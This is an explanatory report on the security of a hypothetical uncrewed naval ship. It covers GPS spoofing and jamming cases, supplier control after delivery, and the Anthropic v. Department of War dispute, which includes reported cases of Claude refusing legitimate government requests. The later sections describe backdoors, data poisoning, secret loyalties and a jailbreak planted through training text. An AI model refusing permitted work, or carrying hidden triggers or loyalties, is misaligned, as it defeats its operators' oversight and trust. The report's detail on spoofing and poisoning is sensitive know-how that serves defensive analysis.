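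An intruder who controls a terminal could also have some influence over where the ship goes. The intruder can't forge the shore station's signed orders but can choose which of them arrive. Suppose the station sends the Dunlin north to look at a contact and later calls it back. If the intruder blocks the recall but lets through the routine messages that reset the ship's thirty-minute timer, the Dunlin stays in the north. Encryption makes this harder, because the intruder has to guess from size and timing which message is the recall. The intruder also can't send the ship anywhere its lawful command hasn't already chosen. Giving each order an end time, after which the ship resumes its patrol, would defeat this attack.

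### Steering a ship with a false position

A GPS receiver calculates its position by timing signals from at least four satellites. The signals are very weak when they reach the Earth, so a nearby transmitter can easily drown them out. This is called jamming, and it leaves the receiver with no position. In spoofing, the attacker imitates the signals, so the receiver reports the wrong position. Civil signals can be imitated because they are unencrypted and their format is public.

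In June 2013 Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas at Austin and two graduate students used false GPS signals to lead the White Rose of Drachs, a 65-metre yacht, off course about 30 miles from Italy. UT Austin News' *Spoofing a Superyacht at Sea* (2013) describes a briefcase-sized device, which the students operated from the upper deck. Its signals gradually overpowered the real ones at the yacht's two GPS antennas without setting off an alarm. The team then shifted the reported position slowly to one side, as if a current were pushing the yacht. The crew steered back towards the planned line, and each correction took the yacht further off course. The chart on the bridge still showed a straight track, although the yacht's wake was curved.

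The crew steer until the chart shows the yacht on its planned line, so a false shift in the reported position moves the yacht an equal distance in the opposite direction. If the attacker shifts the reported position 700 metres to the left, the yacht ends up 700 metres to the right of the line. Bhatti and Humphreys's *Hostile Control of Ships via False GPS Signals* describes a false drift that began at half a metre per second, a speed that adds up to 200 metres in under seven minutes. The detection software that the researchers later ran on the recorded data did not detect the drift at that speed.

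This was direction, since the researchers decided which way the yacht went. But the captain had invited them, and their transmitter was on board, close to the antennas. An attacker on another vessel or ashore would have to follow the target and reach its antennas from a distance, which is much harder. An insider could avoid that problem by hiding a device on the ship.

An uncrewed ship is in some ways an easier target than the yacht. Humphreys recalled that everyone aboard the yacht could feel it turn, but an uncrewed ship has nobody aboard to notice. On many ships the autopilot already relies on GPS to keep the ship on its track, and false signals would lead it to make the same wrong corrections.

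False positions also defeat some of the checks that protect the Dunlin from a stolen key. The software enforces the keep-out zone by comparing the ship's position with a set of coordinates. If that position is wrong by five kilometres, the ship can enter neutral waters while its software calculates that it is still outside them. This can happen even when all its orders are genuine and its limits are unchanged.

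### Spoofing at sea in 2025 and 2026

In May 2025 the container ship MSC Antonia ran aground in the Red Sea. According to Down To Earth's *When GPS lies at sea*, the ship had seemed to its navigators to jump hundreds of miles south and set off in a new direction. Salvage took more than five weeks. Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues (2026), in *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore*, found that ships in the same area had shown false straight-line tracks in January 2025. Those tracks lay on the same latitude as the MSC Antonia's, to the fifth decimal place, which suggests a single source for both. The incident shows that a false position can run a ship aground. It doesn't show that anyone chose the place or the ship, because the January interference had hit at least a dozen vessels at once.

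Raymaker and colleagues analysed the positions that more than 367,000 vessels broadcast between late November 2024 and early February 2025. They looked for impossible movements, such as speeds above 60 knots, and kept the cases in which several ships in one area showed them together. They identified 31 hotspots and found strong evidence of spoofing in at least 22. Near Gaza, dozens of ships appeared to jump to an airport in Jordan. The interference was probably meant for drones or missiles rather than the ships, since no navigator would believe such a jump.

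The method ignores shifts of less than five kilometres and anything that affects only one vessel, so it would have missed the attack on the yacht. Large-scale spoofing is clearly common, but these data can't show how often someone covertly steers a single ship.

The war with Iran brought much more interference. On 28 February 2026 it disrupted navigation on more than 1,100 commercial ships in the Gulf region, according to the shipping intelligence firm Windward (Hunt, 2026, *Ships and planes are vulnerable to GPS jamming*). Some ships' equipment placed them at airports or at a nuclear power plant. Windward said that some tankers turned back, which counts as denial. On 10 March ships off the United Arab Emirates appeared to sail in straight lines towards the Strait of Hormuz. The tracking company MarineTraffic checked these tracks and found that only the ships' reported positions had moved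 (Schuler, 2026, *Electronic Fog of War*). This could mislead anyone watching from a distance, but it was neither denial nor direction.

It is often unclear who is transmitting false navigation signals. Analysts at Starboard Maritime Intelligence told The Insider (*At least 1,000 civilian ships in the Persian Gulf*) that the United Arab Emirates and Qatar, as well as Iran, might be responsible, since false signals can also throw off satellite-guided weapons. A navy's own side may therefore be misdirecting its ships.

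The one suspected case of spoofing used to steer ships deliberately involves Iran. Its Revolutionary Guards seized the tanker Talara in November 2025 and tried to stop another, the Stena Imperative, early in 2026. In Yachting Monthly's *Navigating blind*, Ramsey Faragher, who heads Britain's Royal Institute of Navigation, mentions "speculation" that Iran has at times used spoofing to make crews believe they were still outside its waters. No published evidence confirms this for either tanker. The method would suit capturing an uncrewed ship, because the captor could say that the ship had trespassed.

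### Military signals and inertial navigation

Military GPS signals are encrypted so that an attacker can't predict them and generate convincing copies. An attacker could still, in principle, record the real signals and rebroadcast them with a delay, but this gives less control. Jamming still works because military signals, like civilian ones, are weak when they reach the ship. For a ship that uses military GPS, the main danger is therefore losing the signals rather than being steered by false ones.

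That benefit disappears if the receiver switches to civil signals when it loses the military ones. Faragher describes interference in which powerful jamming first hides the real satellites, and receivers searching for a signal then lock on to a stronger false one. A military ship that accepted civil GPS as a backup could be deceived in the same way.

Inertial navigation needs no outside signal, so an enemy has nothing to jam or imitate. Sensors measure each turn and acceleration, and a computer adds these up from the last known position, but small measurement errors accumulate. A cruder method can go far wrong. In 1995 the GPS antenna cable on the cruise liner Royal Majesty came loose, and the equipment switched to estimating position from compass and speed alone. The crew didn't notice. Bhatti and Humphreys recount that the ship was 31 kilometres off track when it ran aground near Nantucket.

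If the Dunlin's inertial system drifts by one nautical mile a day and GPS stays jammed for the whole ten-day patrol, the ship could end up about 19 kilometres from its calculated position. That error is too large for a patrol beside a neutral coast, so the ship needs an occasional position fix from another source, such as radar bearings on a known headland.

Inertial navigation also slows a spoofer down. If the Dunlin rejects any GPS position that moves away from the inertial estimate faster than normal drift, the attacker can add only about two centimetres of error per second. Moving the ship 200 metres would then take more than two and a half hours, compared with less than seven minutes on the yacht. An attacker could still do it, but would have to stay close to the ship and keep sending the false signal the whole time.

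### What a ship should do when contact is lost

After thirty minutes without contact, the Dunlin locks its launcher and sails to a rendezvous point. Other fallback behaviours are possible, and each gives a jammer a different advantage. The August 2025 outage is a useful test of them because it was an ordinary failure that lasted almost an hour.

| Fallback behaviour | What a jammer gains | Likely result in the August 2025 outage |
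|---|---|---|
| Stop | An idle ship that is easier to find and board | Two dozen boats drifting, as happened |
| Return | An empty patrol area and a ship on a predictable route | Boats heading for harbour and then turning back |
| Continue | A ship that its commanders can't recall | The test goes on without supervision |
| Scuttle (sink itself) | A destroyed ship for the price of some jamming | Two dozen boats on the seabed |

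Scuttling makes sense only when capture would be worse than losing the ship, and loss of contact is poor evidence that capture is near. A ship could instead erase its cryptographic keys and trained models when its sensors detect people climbing aboard, so that an enemy who captured it would get few of its secrets.

If the goal of jamming is to stop the mission, a jammer gains least when the ship is set to continue after losing contact. This is also the most dangerous setting for an armed ship, because its government can't tell it about a ceasefire agreed while it is out of contact. Navies can limit this risk by giving each layer of control its own fallback, so that the ship keeps patrolling with its launcher locked. An enemy could then disarm the ship by jamming it, but could not make it leave the area that way.

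The length of the timer matters as much as what the ship does when it runs out. Without a destroyer in radio range, the Dunlin would have abandoned its patrol halfway through the August outage. A two-hour timer would have kept it in place, but would also let a ship with a fault or a bad order carry on for two hours. A short timer also reduces the amount of jamming an enemy needs to do, because the enemy can switch off the jammer once the ship has turned for the rendezvous point and switch it on again after the ship comes back.

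Returning to the rendezvous point seems a sensible compromise only if the ship can determine its position accurately. An enemy who can both jam the Dunlin's link and falsify its position may be able to bring it somewhere else, and no operator can correct the course while the link is down. Shutting off the engines would prevent an enemy from steering the ship this way, but may make it easier to board.

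## What the maker of the AI can still do after delivery

Jamming the Dunlin's links cuts it off from its navy and from the company that made its software. The company then loses some of its power over the ship but keeps the power it has through the software and trained models already on board.

Suppliers have ordinary reasons to keep some control over their products after delivery, such as repairing faults, collecting licence fees and trying to prevent misuse by customers. But the same control can let a supplier stop the ship or change its behaviour. A government that can give the supplier orders, or an intruder in the supplier's network, may be able to do the same.

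### Which powers reach a ship without a link

| Power | How it works | Effect on a ship cut off from the network |
|---|---|---|
| Remote off switch | The supplier sends a command that shuts the equipment down | None, unless the switch is a timer that somebody has to keep renewing |
| Hosted access | The model runs on the supplier's computers, and the supplier can close the account | The ship has already lost the model |
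| Updates | The supplier sends new software or a new model, or declines to | New ones can't arrive, but earlier ones stay in force |
| Spare parts and data files | The supplier delivers or withholds parts, charts and libraries of radar and sonar signals | Slow, as parts wear out and files go out of date |
| Usage terms | The contract forbids certain uses | None on the equipment, though the navy may be in breach of contract |
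| Trained-in refusals | The supplier trains the model not to perform certain tasks | Full effect |

An off switch that triggers when a timer runs out is worse for a warship than one that needs a command to trigger it. Suppose the Dunlin's navigation software needs a renewal code from the supplier every seven days, and the ship gets one as it leaves for its ten-day patrol. An enemy can stop the ship by jamming the link until the code expires on the seventh day, even if the supplier is loyal. A navy that buys software with an expiring licence should check what happens if the licence expires at sea.

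The maker can also withhold data files, which is harder to notice. If the sonar library had no entry for a new class of submarine, the Dunlin would fail to recognise that submarine but would report no fault, because the library would still work.

Unlike the other powers, refusals need no further action from the supplier. They are also hard to remove. Training stores a model's behaviour in its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its answers, so an engineer can't remove a refusal by deleting a line of code. A navy that has the weights, the right to alter them and enough skilled people could retrain the model, but many customers have none of these.

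### Hosted and local models

With a hosted model, the customer sends data to the supplier's computers and gets answers back. The supplier keeps the weights and can withdraw the service at any time. With a local model, the customer runs a copy on its own machines.

Hosted access to an AI model can end within hours, as a case from June 2026 shows. On 12 June, the US Commerce Department sent the AI company Anthropic a letter ordering it to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models from everyone, according to Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. The government said a tester had got past Fable's safeguards in a way that could help someone build a cyber weapon. Anthropic said the tester had found only minor vulnerabilities, which other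 public models could also find.

The supplier did not want to withdraw the models, but the government with jurisdiction over it effectively had the power to shut them off. This matters to any navy that rents a model from a foreign company. As Rozenshtein notes, a hosted model's weights never leave the supplier's servers, so customers have no copy to fall back on.

A navy can also run the model in its own data centre ashore. The supplier could not then withdraw it, but the Dunlin would still depend on a link that a jammer could cut. Only a copy on board avoids both problems, but it has to fit on the ship's computers, which may mean a smaller and less capable model. An enemy who captures the ship may also capture the weights.

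### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

*Anthropic v. Department of War* is the fullest public examination of what an AI supplier can do after delivery. It concerns Claude, a general language model that reads and writes text and can carry out tasks on a computer. The dispute did not involve ships or their control systems.

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Department of War used Claude Gov, a version for national security work. Anthropic was already retraining that version to accept tasks Claude usually refuses, such as handling classified information, according to The Argument's *Anthropic is somehow both too dangerous to allow and essential*. The contract allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare".

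In autumn 2025 the Department asked for a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could have grave consequences, and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance that AI makes possible. The Department held that the military, not a company, decides which lawful operations to carry out. Joel Thayer, a lawyer quoted in the America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, likewise argued that a company can decline the military's business but can't become embedded in its systems while "reserving a private veto over lawful operations".

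On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he threatened either to designate the company a supply chain risk or to use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its products, and in early March Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws.

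The main justification was a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Anthropic. Michael wrote that the Department would have to operate a "black box controlled by a hostile party", possibly with hidden biases or backdoors. He feared Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He also warned of "drift", meaning the model might get worse as Anthropic introduced new data.

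Michael wrote that one episode raised doubts about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working. An Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. According to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), media reports that Anthropic put into the court record identified the operation as the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding. Before the designation, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told the Department that the company had no objection to that use of Claude.

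Michael also said that Anthropic's leaders had proposed that the Department phone the company in real time to ask for an exception to one of its two prohibitions. This would not work for a ship like the Dunlin, because its operators might need an answer in seconds, possibly under jamming. But the arrangement would not have given Anthropic any technical means of stopping the model.

### What the company could do to a deployed model

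On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) lists the technical facts that neither side disputed:

- A deployed Claude model is static, so it doesn't learn or degrade on its own.
- Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down the model after deployment, and it cannot see what the Department asks it.
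- Anthropic changes Claude by training a new model to replace the old one completely.
- The Department and outside cloud providers test each new model before anyone uses it in operations. Anthropic doesn't run or supervise these tests.
- The usage terms are purely contractual, and Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing them.

Claude Gov does have a monitoring feature that scores the risk of each request. Anthropic can't see the scores, and the feature can't intervene.

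These facts came mostly from a declaration by Anthropic's own head of public sector, Thiyagu Ramasamy. "Undisputed" means that the government offered no evidence against them, and the order does not mention an independent inspection. Still, the government had strong reason to contest them and had the systems in its possession. In its other case, it also "abandoned" the argument that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). This makes it very likely that Anthropic had no off switch for these systems. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reported that the company had denied having any "kill switch" in an April court filing.

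Lin also found, and the government conceded, that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model. She wrote that many suppliers of defence software could try to slip an unwanted function into an update, and that Anthropic differed only in having asked questions and argued in public. On this finding, Anthropic poses no special danger, but the risk from suppliers in general remains.

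### The "trapped in amber" argument

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, ruled 2-1 for the Department in the other case, No. 26-1049. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. Anthropic had said that it had no back door or kill switch. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026) reports the court's answer that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the Department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber".

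A military that wants useful AI has to keep replacing its models, because models improve quickly and old ones fall behind. Anthropic trains the replacements and, by its own account, builds in restrictions on what they will do. So it can affect how the Department's systems work next year even if it has no access to the ones running today. Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Katsas as writing that the Department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic would use this power to block functions the Department considered necessary and contractually authorised.

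The majority also cited occasions when Claude had refused government requests. These involved threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted material describing violence, according to PJ Media's *Claude's Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026). Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer note that Anthropic later resolved these problems. In one of the incidents, in 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial model, and Lin found no sign that the agency was unhappy with Anthropic's fix.

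The refusals are weak evidence that a supplier would turn against its customer, but they show that a trained-in restriction can unintentionally block legitimate work. They are also consistent with Lin's finding that Anthropic couldn't enforce its usage terms technically, because a company can train a model to avoid certain kinds of task and still have no way to enforce a particular contract clause.

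One objection to the amber argument is that the Department tests each replacement and can reject it. If a new Claude refused too much, the Department could keep the old one while it looked for another supplier. But testing has limits. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that, at the hearing in May, Katsas worried that the model might not work as the government wanted and was "still unpredictable". This is a fair concern about language models, including those of Anthropic's competitors.

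Changing suppliers also takes time, and a customer that has called its supplier a threat still depends on it in the meantime. The Department gave its own offices up to 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, even though it said the matter was urgent.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. In her view, Congress wrote the law to deal with subversion and deception, so it does not cover a company that openly enforces limits on its product's use, as Anthropic had, even if the government dislikes those limits. She also warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

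### Two laws and an unfinished case

The two courts reached opposite results partly because they applied different laws. The law in the California case, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it. Lin read this as covering covert acts but not an open disagreement over a contract. The law in the Washington case, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, covers the risk that "any person" may do similar things or "otherwise manipulate" a product.

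The majority considered training a model to refuse tasks to be manipulation in the plain sense of the word, whatever the company's motives. They said they had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" and had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law. Henderson thought "manipulate" should take its meaning from the words beside it, "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", and so should require deception.

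The two laws also differ in procedure. Section 4713 normally gives a company 30 days' notice and a chance to respond, while the § 3252 process takes place entirely inside the Pentagon and gives the company neither, as Lawfare explained early in the dispute. Hegseth cited urgency to skip the notice under § 4713. The majority held that any mistake in doing so was harmless because Anthropic later made its case to the Department and lost.

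The courts disagree about why the government acted against Anthropic, regardless of the statutes. Lin found that the government had punished the company for its public criticism. Among other evidence, she cited an email about their contract talks that Michael sent Amodei on 4 March, a day after the formal designation, saying "I think we are very close here." The D.C. Circuit found that the government had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its public advocacy.

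The majority's reading could cover most companies that supply a warship's software. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* warns that a developer who can push updates, or a hosting company that can cut off a customer for not paying, could count as a supply chain risk. This is a law firm's view of where the reasoning leads, and the government has not announced any such designation. But the broad reading accurately describes what suppliers can do, because someone who can update the Dunlin's navigation software can change what the ship does, whatever their intentions.

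On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that covers every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). On 18 November, the government urged the court to refuse, saying that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse thinks the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). The court had announced no decision by 5 December, so only the designation under § 4713 still stood, not the one under § 3252.

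### How far the case applies to ships

The finding that Anthropic could not reach its deployed models depended on how the Department had installed Claude, so it is weak evidence about any particular ship. A supplier of engine controls, for example, may have a remote diagnostic connection that lets it change settings as well as read them. A navy would have to check each system on board for this kind of access.

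The models on a ship may also be easier to change than Claude. To change Claude, Anthropic has to train a complete replacement, which the Department then tests. But operators can retrain Lockheed Martin's helicopter sonar model during a mission, and nobody could repeat months of testing after each retraining.

Refusals would also look different, because the Dunlin's navigation software follows limits its supplier designed rather than declining requests in words. If a commander wants the Dunlin to block the path of a boat approaching a harbour, software that strictly follows the collision rules may turn the ship away instead. It would do so with no link to the supplier, and the commander might find out only when the ship turned. The navy will usually welcome this limit, but it matters whether the navy knows about it and can change it without asking the supplier.

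Usage terms like Anthropic's might allow a navy to use a model on the Dunlin, where an operator approves each target, but they would conflict with a later decision to let the ship choose its own targets. The supplier could then object, refuse to renew the contract or train the next version differently, but it could not use the contract to intervene on a ship already at sea.

### Fighter jets, buses and chips

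Buyers of physical products have had similar worries. In March 2025, after the United States paused military aid and intelligence sharing with Ukraine, people in several European countries asked whether Washington could remotely disable the F-35 fighter jets it had sold them. The Pentagon office that runs the F-35 programme said there was no kill switch, and Belgium's chief of defence said the F-35 was not a remote-controlled aircraft. These were statements by the seller and a customer, not published test results, but the critics produced no evidence of a switch either.

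The F-35's dependence on its supplier is much better established. Its operators draw spare parts from a shared international pool and get software updates through the American-led programme. The aircraft also needs mission data files to help it recognise the radars and weapons it may meet. Laboratories in the United States prepare these files for most foreign operators. Without this support, an F-35 would still fly at first, but it would become less able to survive against new air defences, and mechanics would eventually run out of parts. Withholding support could therefore matter as much as a kill switch in a long war, but it would be less useful for stopping a single mission at short notice.

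In 2025 Ruter, the public transport operator for the Oslo area, tested two electric buses for remote access, taking them into a mountain to shield them from outside signals. One was a new bus from the Chinese manufacturer Yutong and the other an older bus from the Dutch company VDL. Ruter reported in October that Yutong had direct digital access to its bus for software updates and diagnostics, including access to the battery and power control system over the mobile network. Ruter concluded that Yutong could in theory use this access to stop the bus or make it unusable. The VDL bus could not receive software updates over the air.

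The test showed that a path existed for stopping a bus remotely. Ruter did not report that Yutong had ever used it that way or planned to. Yutong said the connection was for maintenance, which is plausible because many vehicle makers now update their products remotely, but the same connection could serve either purpose. Ruter also found that it could take the bus offline and delay incoming signals to examine updates before they reached the bus.

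A navy could run a similar test on the Dunlin before accepting it from the shipyard. Engineers could isolate the ship, record every connection its equipment tries to make and see which systems each connection reaches. This would find a maintenance modem that nobody had mentioned, but would be much less likely to find a condition hidden in a trained model.

Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, argued against building off switches into chips in an August 2025 blog post. Some American politicians wanted chips to have features for tracking or disabling them, to keep them out of China, and Chinese regulators had summoned Nvidia over suspected backdoors in a chip it sold there. David Reber, the company's chief security officer, wrote in the post that Nvidia's chips had no kill switches or backdoors. He argued that a built-in switch is a permanent weakness that hackers and hostile states will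 try to use. He accepted features such as remotely wiping a lost phone, because the owner chooses to turn them on.

Nvidia had a commercial interest in saying this because it wanted to sell to both countries. Its post presented an argument without test results, so it can't settle what is in the chips. The argument is sound within limits. The KA-SAT intruder turned a supplier's commands against its customers, and an off switch on a warship would attract the same kind of attack from a far more capable enemy. But a navy may need to disable a captured ship that carries missiles, a use for off switches that most of Nvidia's customers don't have. Reber's distinction suggests that a navy that wants an off switch should control it and not give the supplier a copy of the key.

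### Accepting updates or refusing them

After the supplier writes and signs an update for the Dunlin, the navy may test it before someone decides whether to install it. Whoever controls that decision has update authority in practice. If the supplier can push updates straight to the ship, it can repair a dangerous fault in hours, but it can also change the ship's behaviour during a patrol.

The navy can take back control over updates by accepting them only in port and only after its own tests. This removes the danger of a sudden change at sea, but it delays repairs. If testing takes three months and the supplier announces a security flaw when it issues the repair, enemies have three months to exploit it on ships awaiting the update. Even without an announcement, they may be able to find the flaw by comparing the old software with the new.

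Testing can also miss infrequent failures by chance. A model that fails at random once in a thousand situations has about a 5% chance of passing all of 3,000 random tests. A fault that appears only in rare conditions is even harder to find, and a supplier who wanted to hide one would choose conditions that testers were unlikely to try.

A navy might therefore prefer to refuse updates and keep a version it trusts. The supplier could then no longer change the ship's behaviour, though any refusals or hidden features already in the software would remain. The ship would become less effective as enemies introduced new submarines, decoys and forms of jamming. Anyone who could reach the software's known security flaws could still exploit them. A permanent freeze would also rule out the move to post-quantum cryptography.

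Keeping the previous version on board gives a navy some protection, because engineers can restore it if an update goes wrong. But a hostile party who can trigger the restoration can also bring back the flaws that the update fixed.

A navy could repair the software itself if it had the source code, the training data and enough specialists. That would be expensive, and few navies could do it for every system on a ship. The navy's own engineers would also then hold update authority, and a disloyal engineer could misuse it just as a supplier could.

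## Behaviour hidden in a trained model

Anyone who helps to train a model can change how it behaves on a ship, even without access to the ship, its links or its keys. If they hide the change well, the navy may test, accept and install the model without noticing. There is no public case of a backdoored model aboard a warship. The evidence that one is possible comes from laboratory experiments, mostly on language models and software that finds objects in pictures.

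### Why reading the code doesn't reveal it

Suppose a disloyal programmer wanted the Dunlin's camera software to ignore any boat with a certain pattern painted on its hull. In ordinary software, the programmer would have to write an instruction to do this, and a careful reviewer could find it. A trained model has no such instruction, because its behaviour is stored in numbers called weights. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that an attacker can hide a behaviour in a model's weights during training without adding any malicious code. A backdoored model can therefore run on the same code as a clean one.

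Training sets the weights. For each example, the training software gives the example to the model, compares the model's answer with the one in the dataset, and adjusts the weights slightly to bring the two closer. Most pictures teach the model to report boats. If some pictures show a boat with the pattern and the dataset lists no boat there, the same process teaches the model an exception. The exception usually involves many weights, none of which means anything by itself.

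The signature on an update doesn't help either, because a supplier who doesn't know about the exception will sign the file in good faith.

### Backdoors, standing biases and secret loyalties

A backdoor in a model changes its behaviour when a particular trigger appears. The trigger has to be rare in normal use, or users will notice the change. IARPA, the agency that funds research for US intelligence, gives an example in *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders* of a model that tells soldiers from civilians but treats anyone wearing a certain military patch as a civilian. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, describe a drone that works normally until it sees a marker on the battlefield and then fails to attack.

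If the Dunlin had such a trigger, anyone who knew the pattern could paint it on a boat and approach the ship unreported, without a command key or a transmitter. A trigger can also be a date, so that nobody has to be near the ship. *SilentCall* (2026) describes an AI agent that did its normal work but also sent out login credentials whenever the system date was in 2026.

A standing bias affects the model all the time. For example, the Dunlin's camera model might be bad at recognising one navy's frigates. Banerjee and Aarne, writing about political bias, consider this kind of tampering relatively easy to detect because it shows up whenever someone tests for it. But testers can miss it if they check only the overall score. If the model recognises 95% of all other ships but only 60% of those frigates, and the frigates make up 1% of the test pictures, its overall score is still about 94.7%.

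A bias may also arise by accident. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of IARPA's TrojAI research programme, describes "natural" trojans, which are weaknesses that models develop by learning false shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass. A navy with few photographs of a rival's frigates could train a model that has the same weakness a saboteur would have wanted, and the rival could exploit it even though nobody planted it.

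A model has a secret loyalty when somebody has deliberately trained it to advance a particular party's interests without its operators, auditors or users knowing. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* explains that these loyalties vary in what activates them and in how freely the model chooses its actions. They range from very narrow ones, which are much like backdoors, to broad ones, which lead the model to look for opportunities to serve that party in every situation. A mission planning model loyal to a foreign state might move the Dunlin away from that state's submarines whenever fuel or weather gave it a plausible reason, and each decision would look sensible by itself.

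Banerjee and Aarne judged that models were not yet capable of the broad kind but might be soon, and that judgement may already be out of date. The broad kind matters more for general models that plan missions than for a small model that only classifies sounds, because the small model makes no plans.

### Who can tamper with training

**Public training data.** An attacker without access to the developer can try to plant hidden behaviour by publishing or altering material that the developer later collects for training. Reese and colleagues note that large public datasets often depend on files spread over many websites, and that someone who buys a lapsed web address can change the files there. The attacker can't control whether the developer's filters remove the material or whether the model learns the behaviour the attacker intended.

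Banerjee and Aarne report that this has already happened. In their account, a researcher known as Pliny the Liberator planted text in public code repositories. The Chinese model DeepSeek R1 trained on that text, and in 2025 it let users bypass its safeguards. However, Reese and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that hidden triggers were "not currently being seen in the wild". The two groups may be counting different things, since the DeepSeek case was one researcher's demonstration rather than a covert attack by a state.

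**Bought datasets.** To plant hidden behaviour through a bought dataset, an attacker has to be the seller or have access to the seller's files. Naval developers may need many sellers because suitable data are scarce. *SAR Vessel Detection and Gross Tonnage Estimation from Heterogeneous Datasets* (Paltrinieri, Diecidue and colleagues, 2026) combined several datasets because it found no public set of satellite radar images for training a single model to detect ships and estimate their tonnage. Checking the labels on bought images may not reveal tampering. *DETOUR* (2026), a paper on attacks against object detectors, cites a method that leaves the labels consistent with the images.

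**Open-weight base models.** Developers often download a free model and adapt it, so an attacker only needs to publish an altered model that the developer chooses. Researchers have demonstrated this by offering one under a name easily mistaken for that of a trusted model. The TrojAI teams tried their detection methods on models in public repositories and found no coordinated attack on widely used systems.

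**Fine-tuning contractors.** Fine-tuning is further training that adapts a model to a task. To hide behaviour in the model at this stage, an attacker would need to supply some of the examples or run the training. A contractor hired to label sonar recordings would have enough access without seeing the ship's software.

**Insiders at the developer.** An employee may have access to the data, the training computers and the finished weights. Banerjee and Aarne point out that insiders can study the developer's filters and design poisoned examples to pass them, and that senior executives can often override security controls. An insider could also replace the finished weights with another set. Recording a hash of the weights at each stage would expose the swap, but not poisoning done before the first hash.

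### How few poisoned documents are enough

Earlier research assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models hard to poison. Researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025). They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. The documents taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, a harmless effect that is easy to measure.

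With 250 documents, the backdoor worked at every model size, and the models wrote normally without the trigger. It did not work with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. The paper cites an earlier estimate that an attacker could alter enough of Wikipedia to reach about 0.27% of a typical training collection, so an attacker seems well able to supply the required amount.

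The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share when the researchers fine-tuned existing models to obey harmful requests after a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. But the researchers did not test whether a backdoor planted in the first stage of training would survive the later stages that turn a model into a usable assistant. More complicated behaviour may need more examples than producing gibberish does.

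Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, provide some evidence that it does. They fine-tuned language models of three sizes to favour one politician by encouraging extreme acts, but only when the user already held views that would help that politician. In new conversations with such users, the loyalty activated about 70% of the time at all three sizes. It activated in at most 2.5% of conversations where the user didn't hold such views, and in at most 1% where a different politician stood to benefit. Training the loyalty took about 60,000 conversations, while a simple backdoor with a fixed phrase and a fixed reply worked every time after fewer than 900 examples.

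### Backdoors in image recognition

Object detectors are closer to what a ship uses. They draw a box around each object in a picture and label it, so a backdoor can make them miss an object, give it the wrong label or report one that isn't there. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), a survey, describes early work in which adding a small visible patch to a modest fraction of the training pictures created a reliable backdoor without reducing accuracy on normal pictures.

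The trigger's appearance seems to matter little. *BadDet+* (2026) describes tests on traffic-sign pictures with blue, green, red, yellow and multicoloured squares as triggers. The attacks worked about equally well with each. However, the multicoloured square made one of the two detectors less accurate overall, which might have alerted a tester.

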